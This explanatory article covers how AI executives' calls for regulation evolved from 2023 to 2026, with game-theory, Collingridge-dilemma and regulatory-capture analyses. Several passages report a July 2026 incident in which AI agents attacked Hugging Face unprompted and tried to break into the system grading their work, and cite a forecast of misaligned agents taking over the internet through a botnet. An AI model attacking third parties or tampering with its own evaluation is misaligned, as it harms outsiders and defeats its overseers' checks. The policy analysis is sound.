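# Technology executives' calls for AI regulation and the comparison with social-media governance

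## Who is asking for AI rules, and how their position has changed

Since 2023 the heads of several large AI companies have asked governments to regulate the technology they sell. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, made the best-known early request at a US Senate hearing in May 2023. But in 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government to shield it from state AI laws. By late 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival company Anthropic, wanted a law that would let the US government block a company from releasing a model.

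Some executives who call for AI rules argue that governments left social media unregulated for too long, that children were harmed, and that the same should not happen with AI. Marc Benioff, who runs the business software company Salesforce, made this comparison at Davos in January 2026. Others in the industry reject the comparison or see little need for new rules. Most of the dispute concerns the United States, where the companies are based and Congress has passed no general law on AI.

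### Terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that train such models are frontier developers. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model when Altman testified before the Senate in 2023, but it no longer is.

A *binding rule* is a legal requirement with penalties. A company that breaks a voluntary commitment harms its reputation but usually faces no other consequence. Executives and headline writers use "regulation" for both, which causes a lot of confusion about who wants what.

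A *transparency law* requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but it gives the state no power to block a model's release, even if the developer discloses a serious risk. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are the main American examples.

*Preemption* means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. It matters here because several states have passed AI laws while Congress has not. A federal law can set a floor, which lets states be stricter, or a ceiling, which overrides stricter state laws. An executive who asks for "one national standard" may therefore be asking for more regulation than exists today or for less.

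### The companies

Among frontier developers, Altman and Amodei have made the most detailed requests. Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX, also asked for more government oversight in September 2026, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google's AI lab DeepMind, is the other prominent figure in this group.

Executives whose main business is selling AI to other companies, such as Benioff and the leaders of IBM and Microsoft, are in a somewhat different position. Rules on training frontier models may barely affect them, but rules on how AI is used may affect their customers. Microsoft also has a stake in frontier models through its investment in OpenAI, which began in 2019.

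The most prominent executive on the side resisting regulation is Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes the chips that many developers use to train their models. Huang has described the risks of AI as overblown. In September 2026, President Trump called Huang while he was recording a podcast. Huang put the call on speaker, and the two agreed that there was too much alarm about AI, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Someone could believe the risks are overblown and still accept a modest rule. These groupings are also loose, and OpenAI's position in 2025 was closer to Huang's than to its own testimony of two years earlier.

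### 2023: a request for licences

Altman testified on 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He told senators that governments would have to step in to limit the dangers of AI as it grew more capable (O'Brien, 2023, *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*). In his more specific written statement, he wrote that "OpenAI believes that regulation of AI is essential" and suggested that the government consider licensing or registration for models above a capability threshold (Altman, 2023, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*). He wanted the United States to move first and other countries to join, since "to be effective we do need something global" (DW, *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*).

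IBM's witness at the same hearing, Christina Montgomery, instead favoured what she called "precision regulation", which would set rules for particular uses of AI and leave the technology itself alone (Associated Press, 2023). So the difference between companies that train the largest models and companies that mostly sell applications was already visible on the first day.

The senators were more receptive than at any time since. The law firm Pillsbury noted that Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker and Republican Lindsey Graham all supported the idea of a federal AI agency. No such agency followed. President Biden issued an executive order on AI oversight later in 2023 and called on lawmakers to develop policies. In 2024 a bipartisan group formed by Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development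 and safeguards. Little came of the recommendation, according to ABC News. Trump rescinded Biden's order soon after returning to office in 2025.

### 2025: competition with China

The tone changed with the administration. In March 2025, when the White House was collecting comments for a national AI strategy, OpenAI sent a memo asking for preemption of state AI laws, continued freedom to train models on copyrighted material, and export rules that would keep American AI in enough foreign markets. It also asked for public investment in infrastructure and wider government use of AI. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, explained the thinking in an Axios interview, *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era*: "Maybe the biggest risk here is actually missing out on the opportunity." Companies could choose to have their models tested through a remade US AI Safety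 Institute, and those that did would be protected from liability under state AI laws.

In 2025, Lehane also complained that state legislators were writing laws on the assumption that "AI is like social media", whereas OpenAI thought of AI as closer to electricity, something that other systems run on. Ten months later, Benioff used the social-media comparison to argue for rules.

The interview is evidence of a change at OpenAI, though Axios described a change among the top AI companies generally. Anthropic's record is different. By Amodei's account, the company supported SB 53 and the RAISE Act during 2025, a similar law in Illinois in early 2026, and a federal transparency standard. But these were transparency laws, and neither company was still asking for the licences Altman had proposed. In that weaker sense, the whole discussion had moved towards lighter rules.

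### January to June 2026: "urgently", then "binding"

Amodei still held this position at the start of 2026. In an essay that SiliconANGLE (2026) covered on 26 January, he wrote that "the right place to start is with transparency legislation".

Altman followed on 19 February at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the fourth in a yearly series of international meetings on AI. He said of the need for regulation or safeguards, "We obviously do, urgently, like we have for other powerful technologies." Daily Sabah's *AI regulation 'urgently' needed, OpenAI's Altman says* (2026) contrasted this with his warning a year earlier that too tight an approach could hold the United States back. As reported, the remark was little more than a change of emphasis. Altman did not name a specific rule, and he made the point while arguing that no one company or country should control AI.

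Amodei's change in June was larger. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency had been the right policy when the risks were hard to specify, but that the time had come for "more serious and binding regulation". His model was the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. The immediate reason for the change was Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview, whose skill at finding security flaws had persuaded him that the danger was no longer hypothetical. Trump signed an executive order on AI the same month. Amodei welcomed it as an incremental step but asked for further steps.

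### September 2026: the call to slow down

In July 2026 a group of AI agents running on OpenAI's models attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, without being told to. In early September Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned with a public warning about human extinction. According to *Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026), the two events together pushed AI regulation to the top of the news for a week.

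The chief executives responded within days of each other. On 11 September Altman told *Fortune* that OpenAI favoured an industry-wide slowdown, coordinated with its competitors. The next day, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed slowing the growth of AI capabilities in three steps. Anthropic would take the first step alone while asking governments to require it of everyone else. Altman backed him over the weekend. On Monday 14 September Microsoft published a code of conduct intended to keep humans in control of AI.

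These requests differed, although newspapers reported them as one call for regulation. Amodei wanted government to compel other frontier developers. Altman wrote in his weekend post, "Where we will need the help of our government is for international coordination." Microsoft's code was a voluntary commitment. The two leading companies also disagreed about the negotiation then under way in the Senate Commerce Committee. Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the most supportive of the talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were sceptical. The sceptics feared that the talks would end with the industry policing itself.

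### The answer from Washington

Trump replied the same Monday. He wrote on social media that the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX", and that there was "a SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. He said the one guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also asked why the leaders of an industry would want rules that might bankrupt them, which is a reasonable question. His administration had, however, already acted against Anthropic. According to ABC News, the Pentagon had tried to label the company a security risk, and the government had temporarily banned one of its more advanced models.

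Other Republicans were less enthusiastic than the president but did not oppose him. Vice President JD Vance expressed caution about new limits. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, mostly deferred to the White House and spoke of a "partnership" with AI companies. Senator Josh Hawley broke with the party by opening an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Democrats pressed for more but were in the minority in both chambers.

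That left little time before the November midterm elections. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask the Senate to pass by unanimous consent a bill requiring a "kill switch" for AI, controlled by the companies, not the government. He said in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) that anything broader "would be impossible" before the elections and probably in the session after them too. Congress's record supported his prediction, since a bipartisan bill on children's online safety, the nearest thing to a federal response to social media, had stalled repeatedly. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," said Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat and former technology executive.

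The public was more worried about AI than the president was. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cited polling in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". In another poll, 60% of voters thought AI executives were "telling the truth about real dangers".

On 29 September, two weeks after the "hoax" posts, Trump met the same executives at the White House. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) lists Musk, Amodei, Huang, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman, who represented OpenAI. Six AI firms signed a voluntary accord on "Super Intelligence", Trump's new name for AI. They agreed to maintain internal controls, submit to audits and give their boards a role in oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence'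 Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. That would be a considerable reversal, since Trump had just said that he was the only guardrail AI needed.

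### After the midterms

Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating its own draft federal bill, which became public in mid-October (CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, 2026). In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had already introduced in Congress.

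In November the Democrats won the House and the Senate, and they take control in January 2027. A spokesperson for Schumer said that AI would be "a top priority of the new Democratic majority". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, set out five principles for legislation, including mandatory testing and a government power to block a model. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), a critical article in the conservative *National Review*, described a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic.

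It is doubtful that the new majority can enact anything. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects the administration to veto whatever Congress passes, and an override takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, is more hopeful and thinks some Republicans may cooperate, having "seen the consequences of their inaction". Both spoke to Stanton (2026) for *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Parthasarathy also believes that voters used the midterms to express unhappiness about AI. The polls make this plausible, but it is hard to separate the effect of AI from that of everything else on the ballot.

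In early December Amodei replied to a critic on X who doubted that Anthropic would back strong rules. He promised that the company would support all five of his principles in state and federal bills, with federal preemption serving mainly as a floor. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) published a translation of the post in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). The position on preemption may matter most, because if Trump vetoes a federal law, binding rules can come only from the states, and a company that wants such rules has to leave the states free to act.

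## The reasons executives give for binding rules

Executives who ask for binding rules rely mostly on five arguments, often making several in the same speech. They may also have commercial reasons for asking, but their arguments can still be good and should be judged on their merits.

### Harm to people outside the deal

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei gives the example of Anthropic's classifiers, separate programs that detect and block model answers that could help someone build a biological weapon. On some models, they account for close to 5% of the cost of running the model for users. Anthropic's customers get little for that money. The people who benefit are the potential victims of an attack, who have no contract with Anthropic. Economists call such effects on outsiders externalities, and Amodei calls this one "a classic negative externalities problem".

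The argument is that a developer chooses how much to spend on safety, but part of the harm from spending too little falls on people who are neither its owners nor its customers. A company that counts only its own costs will therefore spend less than those people would want, so the state should either require the spending or make the company pay for the harm. The legal scholar Kolt (2024) had already argued that organisations building AI are "unlikely to bear the social cost" of the harm their systems cause, and thought the case for intervention strong. The attack on Hugging Face fits this argument, since Hugging Face had nothing to do with the task OpenAI's agents were working on.

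Mark Zuckerberg replies that AI companies already face "significant liability", according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). If courts make a developer pay in full for the harm its models do, the cost is no longer external and this argument for binding rules fails. His answer works well for harm of ordinary size with an obvious cause, but less well for the disasters that worry Amodei. Compensation comes only after the harm, a company cannot pay out more than it owns, and the victims of a biological attack may never learn which model, if any, helped the attacker.

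The argument does not show how strict a rule should be. Spending 5% on classifiers could be far too little or a waste, depending on how likely attacks are and how many of them the classifiers would stop.

### The race between companies

When Amodei wrote about the classifiers, no law required companies to keep them, and a company that dropped them would save money. He feared a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company would do better by dropping the classifiers whatever the others did, but all would be worse off than if they had all kept them. Kolt describes the same pressure, which pushes leading labs to outpace competitors regardless of the consequences for society.

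The argument that rules must bind every company depends on two premises: caution takes time or money that a company does not fully recover from its customers, and a rival that skips it wins the business. If both are true, a company that is careful alone loses ground without making anyone much safer, because the rival goes ahead anyway.

A small game with invented payoffs makes the logic easier to check. Companies A and B each choose to be careful or to go fast. Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's.

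| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A goes fast** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by going fast. Going fast is better by 1 in both cases, so A goes fast. B reasons the same way, so each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had been careful.

A regulator could charge any company that goes fast a penalty *p*. If its rival is careful, A then gets 3 by being careful and 4 − *p* by going fast. If its rival goes fast, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 − *p* by going fast. When *p* is greater than 1, A does better by being careful in both cases. The same is true of its rival, so both companies are careful, both get 3, and neither pays the penalty. A company can therefore sincerely ask for a rule that binds it, because the same rule binds its rival.

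How well a fine deters a company depends on the chance of being caught. If inspectors catch only one fast company in four, the fine has to be above 4. This helps explain why Amodei put outside evaluators, working inside each company, first in his September plan. He calls them the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down.

The game has a serious omission, the public. Two airlines in a price war face the same payoff table, with "careful" standing for high fares. A law against cheap tickets would make both airlines better off, but it wouldn't serve the public interest because passengers would pay more. The race argument is therefore incomplete without the argument about outsiders, since slowing both companies down is worthwhile only if their speed harms other people.

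Rewarding caution would work as well as penalizing haste. If customers pay a careful company a premium worth more than 1, the dilemma disappears and a law is unnecessary. Zuckerberg similarly expects market forces and competition to push companies towards safe models (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*).

Some of the best evidence for his view comes from Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's focus on safety has helped it win large corporate customers, because many of the same measures make its models more reliable and easier to control. Amodei believes in what he calls a "race to the top". In November he described asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's practices had persuaded them to join. He writes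 that those companies almost always took much more interest in the practice afterward.

But customers mostly reward the kinds of safety they notice. A bank will pay for a model that follows instructions, but has less reason to pay for one that refuses to help a stranger develop a pathogen. Amodei still considers the race to the bottom "very real".

The investor David Sacks asked in September why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). In the game, companies can slow down without permission, but the payoff for a company that does so alone falls from 1 to 0. Zuckerberg says Meta delayed its Muse AI agent for several months to make it safe and secure, and "didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would". His example suggests that the real payoff for slowing down alone is not always 0, at least when the delay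 lasts months and the company has other income like Meta's.

Sacks's question also has a more literal answer, which is that companies need something like government permission to coordinate some kinds of slowdown. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will require government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

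### A rival the rule does not reach

Now suppose that B is a foreign company and the penalty, set at 2, applies only to A. Caution is now better for A whatever B does. A gets 3 rather than 2 if B is cautious, and 0 rather than −1 if B chooses speed. B's payoffs haven't changed, so it still prefers speed, and A gets 0 while B gets 4. Without the rule each would have got 1, so the rule leaves A worse off by 1 and B better off by 3.

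The strongest argument against new rules is that they could put the American lead over China in AI at risk. Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump in a private call that he opposed a national AI regulator, and warned that a delay of "even a month" could endanger that lead (Tech Times UK's *Zuckerberg Privately Warned Trump on AI Regulation* (2026)). Huang wants the United States to move "as fast as we can", though without releasing unsafe products, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. Amodei accepts part of this argument and rejects a complete halt, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

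One reply is to extend the rule internationally. *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that Altman has called for a compact between Washington and Beijing as well as for American regulation. In January, Amodei was "generally a skeptic" about international cooperation on AI, with a possible exception for biological weapons. By September, global coordination was the third step of his plan, and in November he welcomed a new hotline on which the United States and China can report incidents to each other. The hotline is progress, but B in the game still faces no penalty for going fast.

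Amodei also wants to slow the rival down through strict controls on the export of AI chips. He wrote in January that China was several years behind in making the best chips in quantity. If the rival is slow, the leader has time to be careful. Losing a month matters a great deal if the lead is two months and very little if it is two years, so Zuckerberg's warning is hard to assess without an estimate of the lead, which he did not give.

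The payoffs may also be wrong. If a badly controlled system would harm the country that built it as much as anyone else, winning carelessly might be worth only 2, not 4. B would then prefer caution if A is careful, by 3 to 2, and prefer speed only if A is going fast. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each side would be content to go slowly if it could be sure the other was doing the same.

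Export controls may make that assurance harder to get. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a critic who accuses Amodei of ignoring the "security dilemma", in which each state's defensive measures look aggressive to the other and both end up in an arms race. Amodei wants both cooperation with China on safety and strict controls on chip exports, two aims that are in tension but may be compatible.

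### Slow laws and the Collingridge dilemma

In June, Amodei compared legislators to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. He noted that AI models could barely program four years earlier, but now wrote most of the new code at the leading AI developers. Congress can take that long to pass a single law. If capabilities change within months, laws take years, and a capable but unsafe model could do great damage in between, legislators have to start before the damage is visible. OpenAI's Chris Lehane reached the same conclusion in September, writing in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that "the greater risk now is waiting too long" (Lehane, 2026).

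But the first two premises also support waiting. When a technology changes quickly, a slow legislature will often write rules that no longer fit it. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points out that many bills treat AI as a static technology and that their definitions may not fit future models. Amodei has seen this problem with Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy. When the company commits to a fixed list of requirements, he writes, the ones that matter little are likely to take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks turn out not to be on the list. A statute is much harder to amend than a company's own policy, so the argument from speed supports rules that somebody can update quickly. Lehane asks for regulation that can "evolve as the technology does", which in practice means giving an agency a good deal of discretion.

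Amodei connects the problem to the Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. When a technology is new, a government could change course easily, but the technology's effects are hard to foresee. By the time the effects are clear, companies and users depend on the technology and resist change.

Anthropic tried to resolve the dilemma by supporting transparency laws first and binding rules later. According to Amodei, the company expected in 2023 and 2024 that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but it could not say what form the danger would take or how to test for it, so a detailed law would have been guesswork. A transparency law puts little burden on companies and produces information that legislators can later use to write narrow binding rules. In January Amodei said that if "truly strong evidence"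 of risk appeared, the rules should be proportionately strong.

He applies the same reasoning to slowing AI development. The 2023 calls for a pause made little sense to him because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers. Studying the dangers with those models would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He thinks that if development slowed in 2026, researchers would have something to study in the extra time.

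In June, the evidence that changed his mind was Claude Mythos Preview, and he thought biological risks might soon follow those in cybersecurity. By September he had two more reasons, which were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and that Hugging Face had been attacked in July. He cites METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, which investigated the attack. The agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to break into the system grading their work. No one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

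Amodei wrote that milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier developer should act as if the July incident had been its own. At Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference, he compared this to a carmaker checking its own record after hearing about a competitor's brake failure (Stanciuc, 2026, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*).

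OpenAI gives similar reasons. Lehane reports that AI agents can perform some research tasks that would take skilled people several days, and the jump in capabilities led the company to support California bills that it had earlier declined to endorse. Amodei writes that recursive self-improvement is "starting to happen", while Lehane says that the fully autonomous kind is not happening today. Both can be right, but anyone drafting a law on the subject will have to choose a definition.

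The incident is strong evidence that a leading company could lose control of its agents and that the agents could then harm a third party. Based on it, Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. He may be right, but one minor incident is not enough to establish this forecast.

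The sequence also has a weakness, because nobody set in advance what evidence would justify moving from transparency to binding rules. The companies that produced the evidence therefore also decided when it was enough. Amodei's main evidence in June was his own company's product. If Collingridge was right, waiting for proof also makes the technology harder to control. Amodei concedes that early government action is "at least a year out of step" with AI's progress.

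### Who has the standing to decide

At the G7 summit in mid-2026, Altman told leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." He said technologists have special knowledge about AI but no "special wisdom about humanity" (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Governments Must Lead on AI Governance*, 2026).

He seems to reason that elected governments should make the rules because decisions about the most powerful models affect everybody, companies answer to their owners rather than to the public, and expertise does not give anyone the right to decide for others. Lehane adds that frontier labs currently "largely set their own rules". Amodei ranks AI companies fourth on his list of who might misuse AI to seize power, behind the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centres. He does not trust governments with full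 control either, and wants checks on both companies and governments.

Altman's argument is hard to dispute, but it only addresses who should decide. An elected government may decide against new rules, which is roughly what Trump did in September, and by Altman's reasoning he was entitled to. Executives who think he was wrong need one of the other arguments to show why.

It also matters who writes the proposals. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom and calls the present situation a recipe for the worst possible outcomes. But he objects to Amodei setting the pace, since Anthropic is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. If companies lack the standing to decide how fast to go, they can hardly dictate the terms on which governments slow them down. Amodei could fairly answer that he only proposes and legislators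 remain free to refuse, but in practice their freedom depends on what they know. The companies hold most of Altman's "special knowledge", which is one way regulatory capture can begin.

### Trust and adoption

Lehane's last argument is for people who care more about American leadership than about preventing catastrophe. He writes that a technical lead will matter little if people, institutions and governments do not trust AI enough to use it. He argues that binding safeguards would create that trust, so they are "part of the infrastructure required for widespread adoption".

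This claim is doubtful when applied to consumers. More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, though one would expect people to be wary on that subject. Either they trust the product without a binding rule or they use it without much trust, and the American polls suggest that many do the latter. Altman himself told the G7 that the question of whether AI is useful "has been settled".

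Lehane's argument is stronger for institutions. A hospital or a bank has to answer for its mistakes but cannot easily inspect a frontier model, just as passengers cannot inspect an aircraft. An official certificate might well persuade it to buy. There seems to be room for growth. *“AI 속도 조절” vs “기술로 해결”⋯아모데이·젠슨황 엇갈린 해법* (정, 2026) reports Amodei's estimate at Dreamforce that present uses capture only 5 to 10% of AI's potential value. Amodei was making a different point, that business could keep growing while development slowed.

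Huang starts from the same premise but reaches the opposite conclusion. In an interview for Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026), he argued that the greater danger is scaring workers and companies away from AI. If he is right, campaigning for rules erodes some of the trust that the rules are supposed to create, though it is hard to tell which effect is larger. Amodei rejects the idea that AI needs "better marketing" and says that people worry because the risks are real.

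### The case against new rules

"We don't need any new laws. We don't need new regulations," Huang told the Dreamforce audience in September, shortly after Amodei had left the same stage. According to 정, Huang argues that safety comes first but is an engineering problem, and that good engineering does not require choosing between safety and speed. In his view, companies can manage the risks with enough testing, they should not release a product they cannot show is safe, and the market already keeps them in check.

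Another objection is that delay could harm people who would benefit from better models. Researchers from Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard and OpenAI used an OpenAI model on 376 unsolved cases of rare genetic diseases in children and reached a diagnosis in 18. Families in the remaining cases have reason to want a better model soon. Amodei agrees with much of this. He accepts that regulators often lack the information they need and that a bad law can produce "safety theater", and he wants regulators to approve new medical treatments faster.

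Huang's principle that companies should hold back unsafe products is very close to the rule Amodei wants, but Huang leaves the checking to the seller, who has the most to gain from a favourable result. Holding back a release also doesn't stop agents from causing damage while the developer is still evaluating them. Lehane would limit the requirements to the few laboratories with the most capable systems, so a start-up with much less capable systems would lose little.

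Zuckerberg's version has a similar gap. He trusts each lab to move at a safe pace, yet he also urges companies to spend most of their computing power on serving people "rather than racing towards recursive self-improvement". The advice is sensible, but it assumes some of them are racing. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg’s race to the bottom*, replies to him largely from his record in social media. That record is a reason to be wary of his assurances, but does not by itself show that liability is too weak in AI. Benioff, who interviewed both Amodei and Huang at Dreamforce, took a middle position. He said the labs can set their own pace and must be held accountable, but left open who should hold them accountable.

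A developer makes a model open by publishing its weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download and run it. Huang argued for openness in Paris in June 2025, telling reporters, "Don't do it in a dark room and tell me it's safe" (Fortune (2025)). Outsiders can examine an open model. A hospital can run one without sending its data to anyone, and no small group of companies controls who may use it. A law that assumes the developer can always switch a model off would in effect ban open models. OpenAI shares some of this concern, and Lehane warns against frontier safety rules that become "open-weights policy by another name".

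Open models are easier to inspect but harder to control, because anyone who runs one on their own machine can leave out the classifier, and the developer cannot recall a copy. For now, a rule limited to frontier models would not cover most open models, which Lehane says compete on cost, control and speed of response. He also expects open models to approach today's frontier and spread widely. If they do, legislators will have to either tighten the rule or accept the risk.

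*Speculative risk.* Huang calls the idea that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense", and he urged policymakers not to restrict the technology over scenarios that have not materialised. In September he put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero. Dina (2026) points out in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that weeks earlier Huang had said labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control. The two statements are compatible, since a company can lose control of AI that will not end the world. For the same reason, a zero chance of extinction is not an argument against a rule on cyberattacks.

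The better form of the objection is that new rules may be unfair. They place definite burdens today on companies and users, many of whom do not believe in the danger, and people could justify almost any restriction by imagining a danger. Amodei takes this objection seriously. He thinks a credible risk is reason enough for Anthropic to accept significant burdens itself, but he is more cautious about imposing them on others. He thinks the best objection to his fears about biological weapons is that the people who might want to use one may lack the patience for months of work, even with an AI to guide them, but he calls this "very flimsy protection".

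The objection is now much weaker in cybersecurity, because AI agents have already attacked a company that had nothing to do with their task. It still has some merit for biological weapons and loss of control, where much depends on how likely an accident is. If there is a 1% chance of an accident that costs $300 billion, the expected loss is $3 billion. A rule that costs $1 billion is then worth having if it removes more than a third of the risk, even though the accident will probably never happen. If the chance is zero, as Huang believes it is for the worst case, the same rule wastes $1 billion.

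## The commercial reasons a company may have to ask for rules

Trump asked in September why an industry's leaders would want rules that might bankrupt them. Economists answer that some rules make the companies they apply to richer. Economists described several ways this can happen decades before anyone proposed licensing AI models.

### Rules that an industry acquires

In the classic text, *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that an industry as a rule acquires its regulation, which works "primarily for its benefit". An industry can want four things from the state: money, control over the entry of new rivals, help against substitutes (butter producers would like to suppress margarine) and fixed prices. Stigler thought most industries would prefer control over entry to money, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who share it. American quotas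 on imported oil cost consumers at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. Oil refiners could have asked for cash instead, but they would have had to share it with every new refinery.

Stigler had many examples. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk lines since its creation in 1938. In the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Stigler also compared weight limits across the states. The limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks and where trains mostly ran long distances, on which trucks competed less. They were also looser where the roads were better, as one would expect if states were protecting their roads.

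The licence Altman suggested in 2023 would be a control over entry in Stigler's sense. But Stigler also thought politics limits what an industry can get. Small firms have more influence over a legislature than over a market. The smallest refiners, for example, received oil quotas worth 11.4% of their daily input, compared with 3.8% for the largest. Regulation also causes expensive procedural delays and gives outsiders a say in how the industry runs.

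People now call this *regulatory capture*, meaning that a regulator or a rule comes to serve the regulated industry, or part of it, instead of the public. Stigler never used the phrase in his article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. An anniversary essay in ProMarket lists five weaknesses of the article. The first is overclaiming, and the essay's main example is the line about industries acquiring regulation.

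Stigler believed that voters would have rejected the oil quotas in a direct and informed vote. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) offers an explanation of how such laws pass, based partly on his own experience. In 1976 he had joined a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations, and was surprised to find that some industry representatives were afraid he would get rid of costly rules. He named his explanation after two groups that support laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they shut down the competition for a day. Yandle thought such efforts succeed best when they can be tied to a serious public concern.

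AI raises a serious public concern, and many people campaign on it sincerely. It is harder to say whether any company is a bootlegger, and an executive can believe in the danger and also profit from the law.

### Raising rivals' costs

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when a costly rule is profitable. In their model one dominant firm sets the price and many small firms follow it. If the dominant firm sells *x* units at price *p* with an average cost of *AC*, its profit is (*p* − *AC*) × *x*. Now a rule raises everybody's costs. The small firms produce less, so the dominant firm can sell as much as before at a higher price. Its profit changes by

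(Δ*p* − Δ*AC*) × *x*,

where Δ*p* is the rise in price and Δ*AC* is the rise in the firm's own average cost. The rule pays if the price rise is larger than the cost rise.

Suppose a company sells 10 million subscriptions at $20 each, with an average cost of $15. Its profit is $50 million. A rule then adds 50 cents to its average cost. If the rule also lets it charge $22, its profit rises to $65 million. If the price rises by only 30 cents, its profit falls to $48 million, and it should oppose the rule. The price can barely rise if customers would rather go without the product than pay more.

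This method has advantages over a price war because the dominant firm does not have to lose money first, and its rivals do not have to leave the market for it to work. Salop and Scheffman mention government regulation and product standards among the possible ways to do this, and add that a mandatory standard may cost the dominant firm almost nothing.

This applies to the classifiers that Anthropic already pays for. A law requiring every frontier developer to use classifiers would leave Anthropic's average cost unchanged and raise the costs of any rival without them, so Anthropic would profit from even a tiny price rise. The same law would solve the prisoner's dilemma that Amodei complains about. Anthropic would therefore be expected to ask for it whether its motive was commercial or public-spirited.

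### A fixed cost of $20 million

Many compliance costs hardly depend on a company's size. A small developer needs lawyers, auditors and a reporting system, much as a large one does. The table uses an invented rule that costs every company $20 million a year, first without an exemption and then with one for companies with revenue below $500 million.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost as a share of revenue, exemption below $500 million |
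|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 20% | 0% |
| $499 million | 4.0% | 0% |
| $501 million | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| $10 billion | 0.2% | 0.2% |

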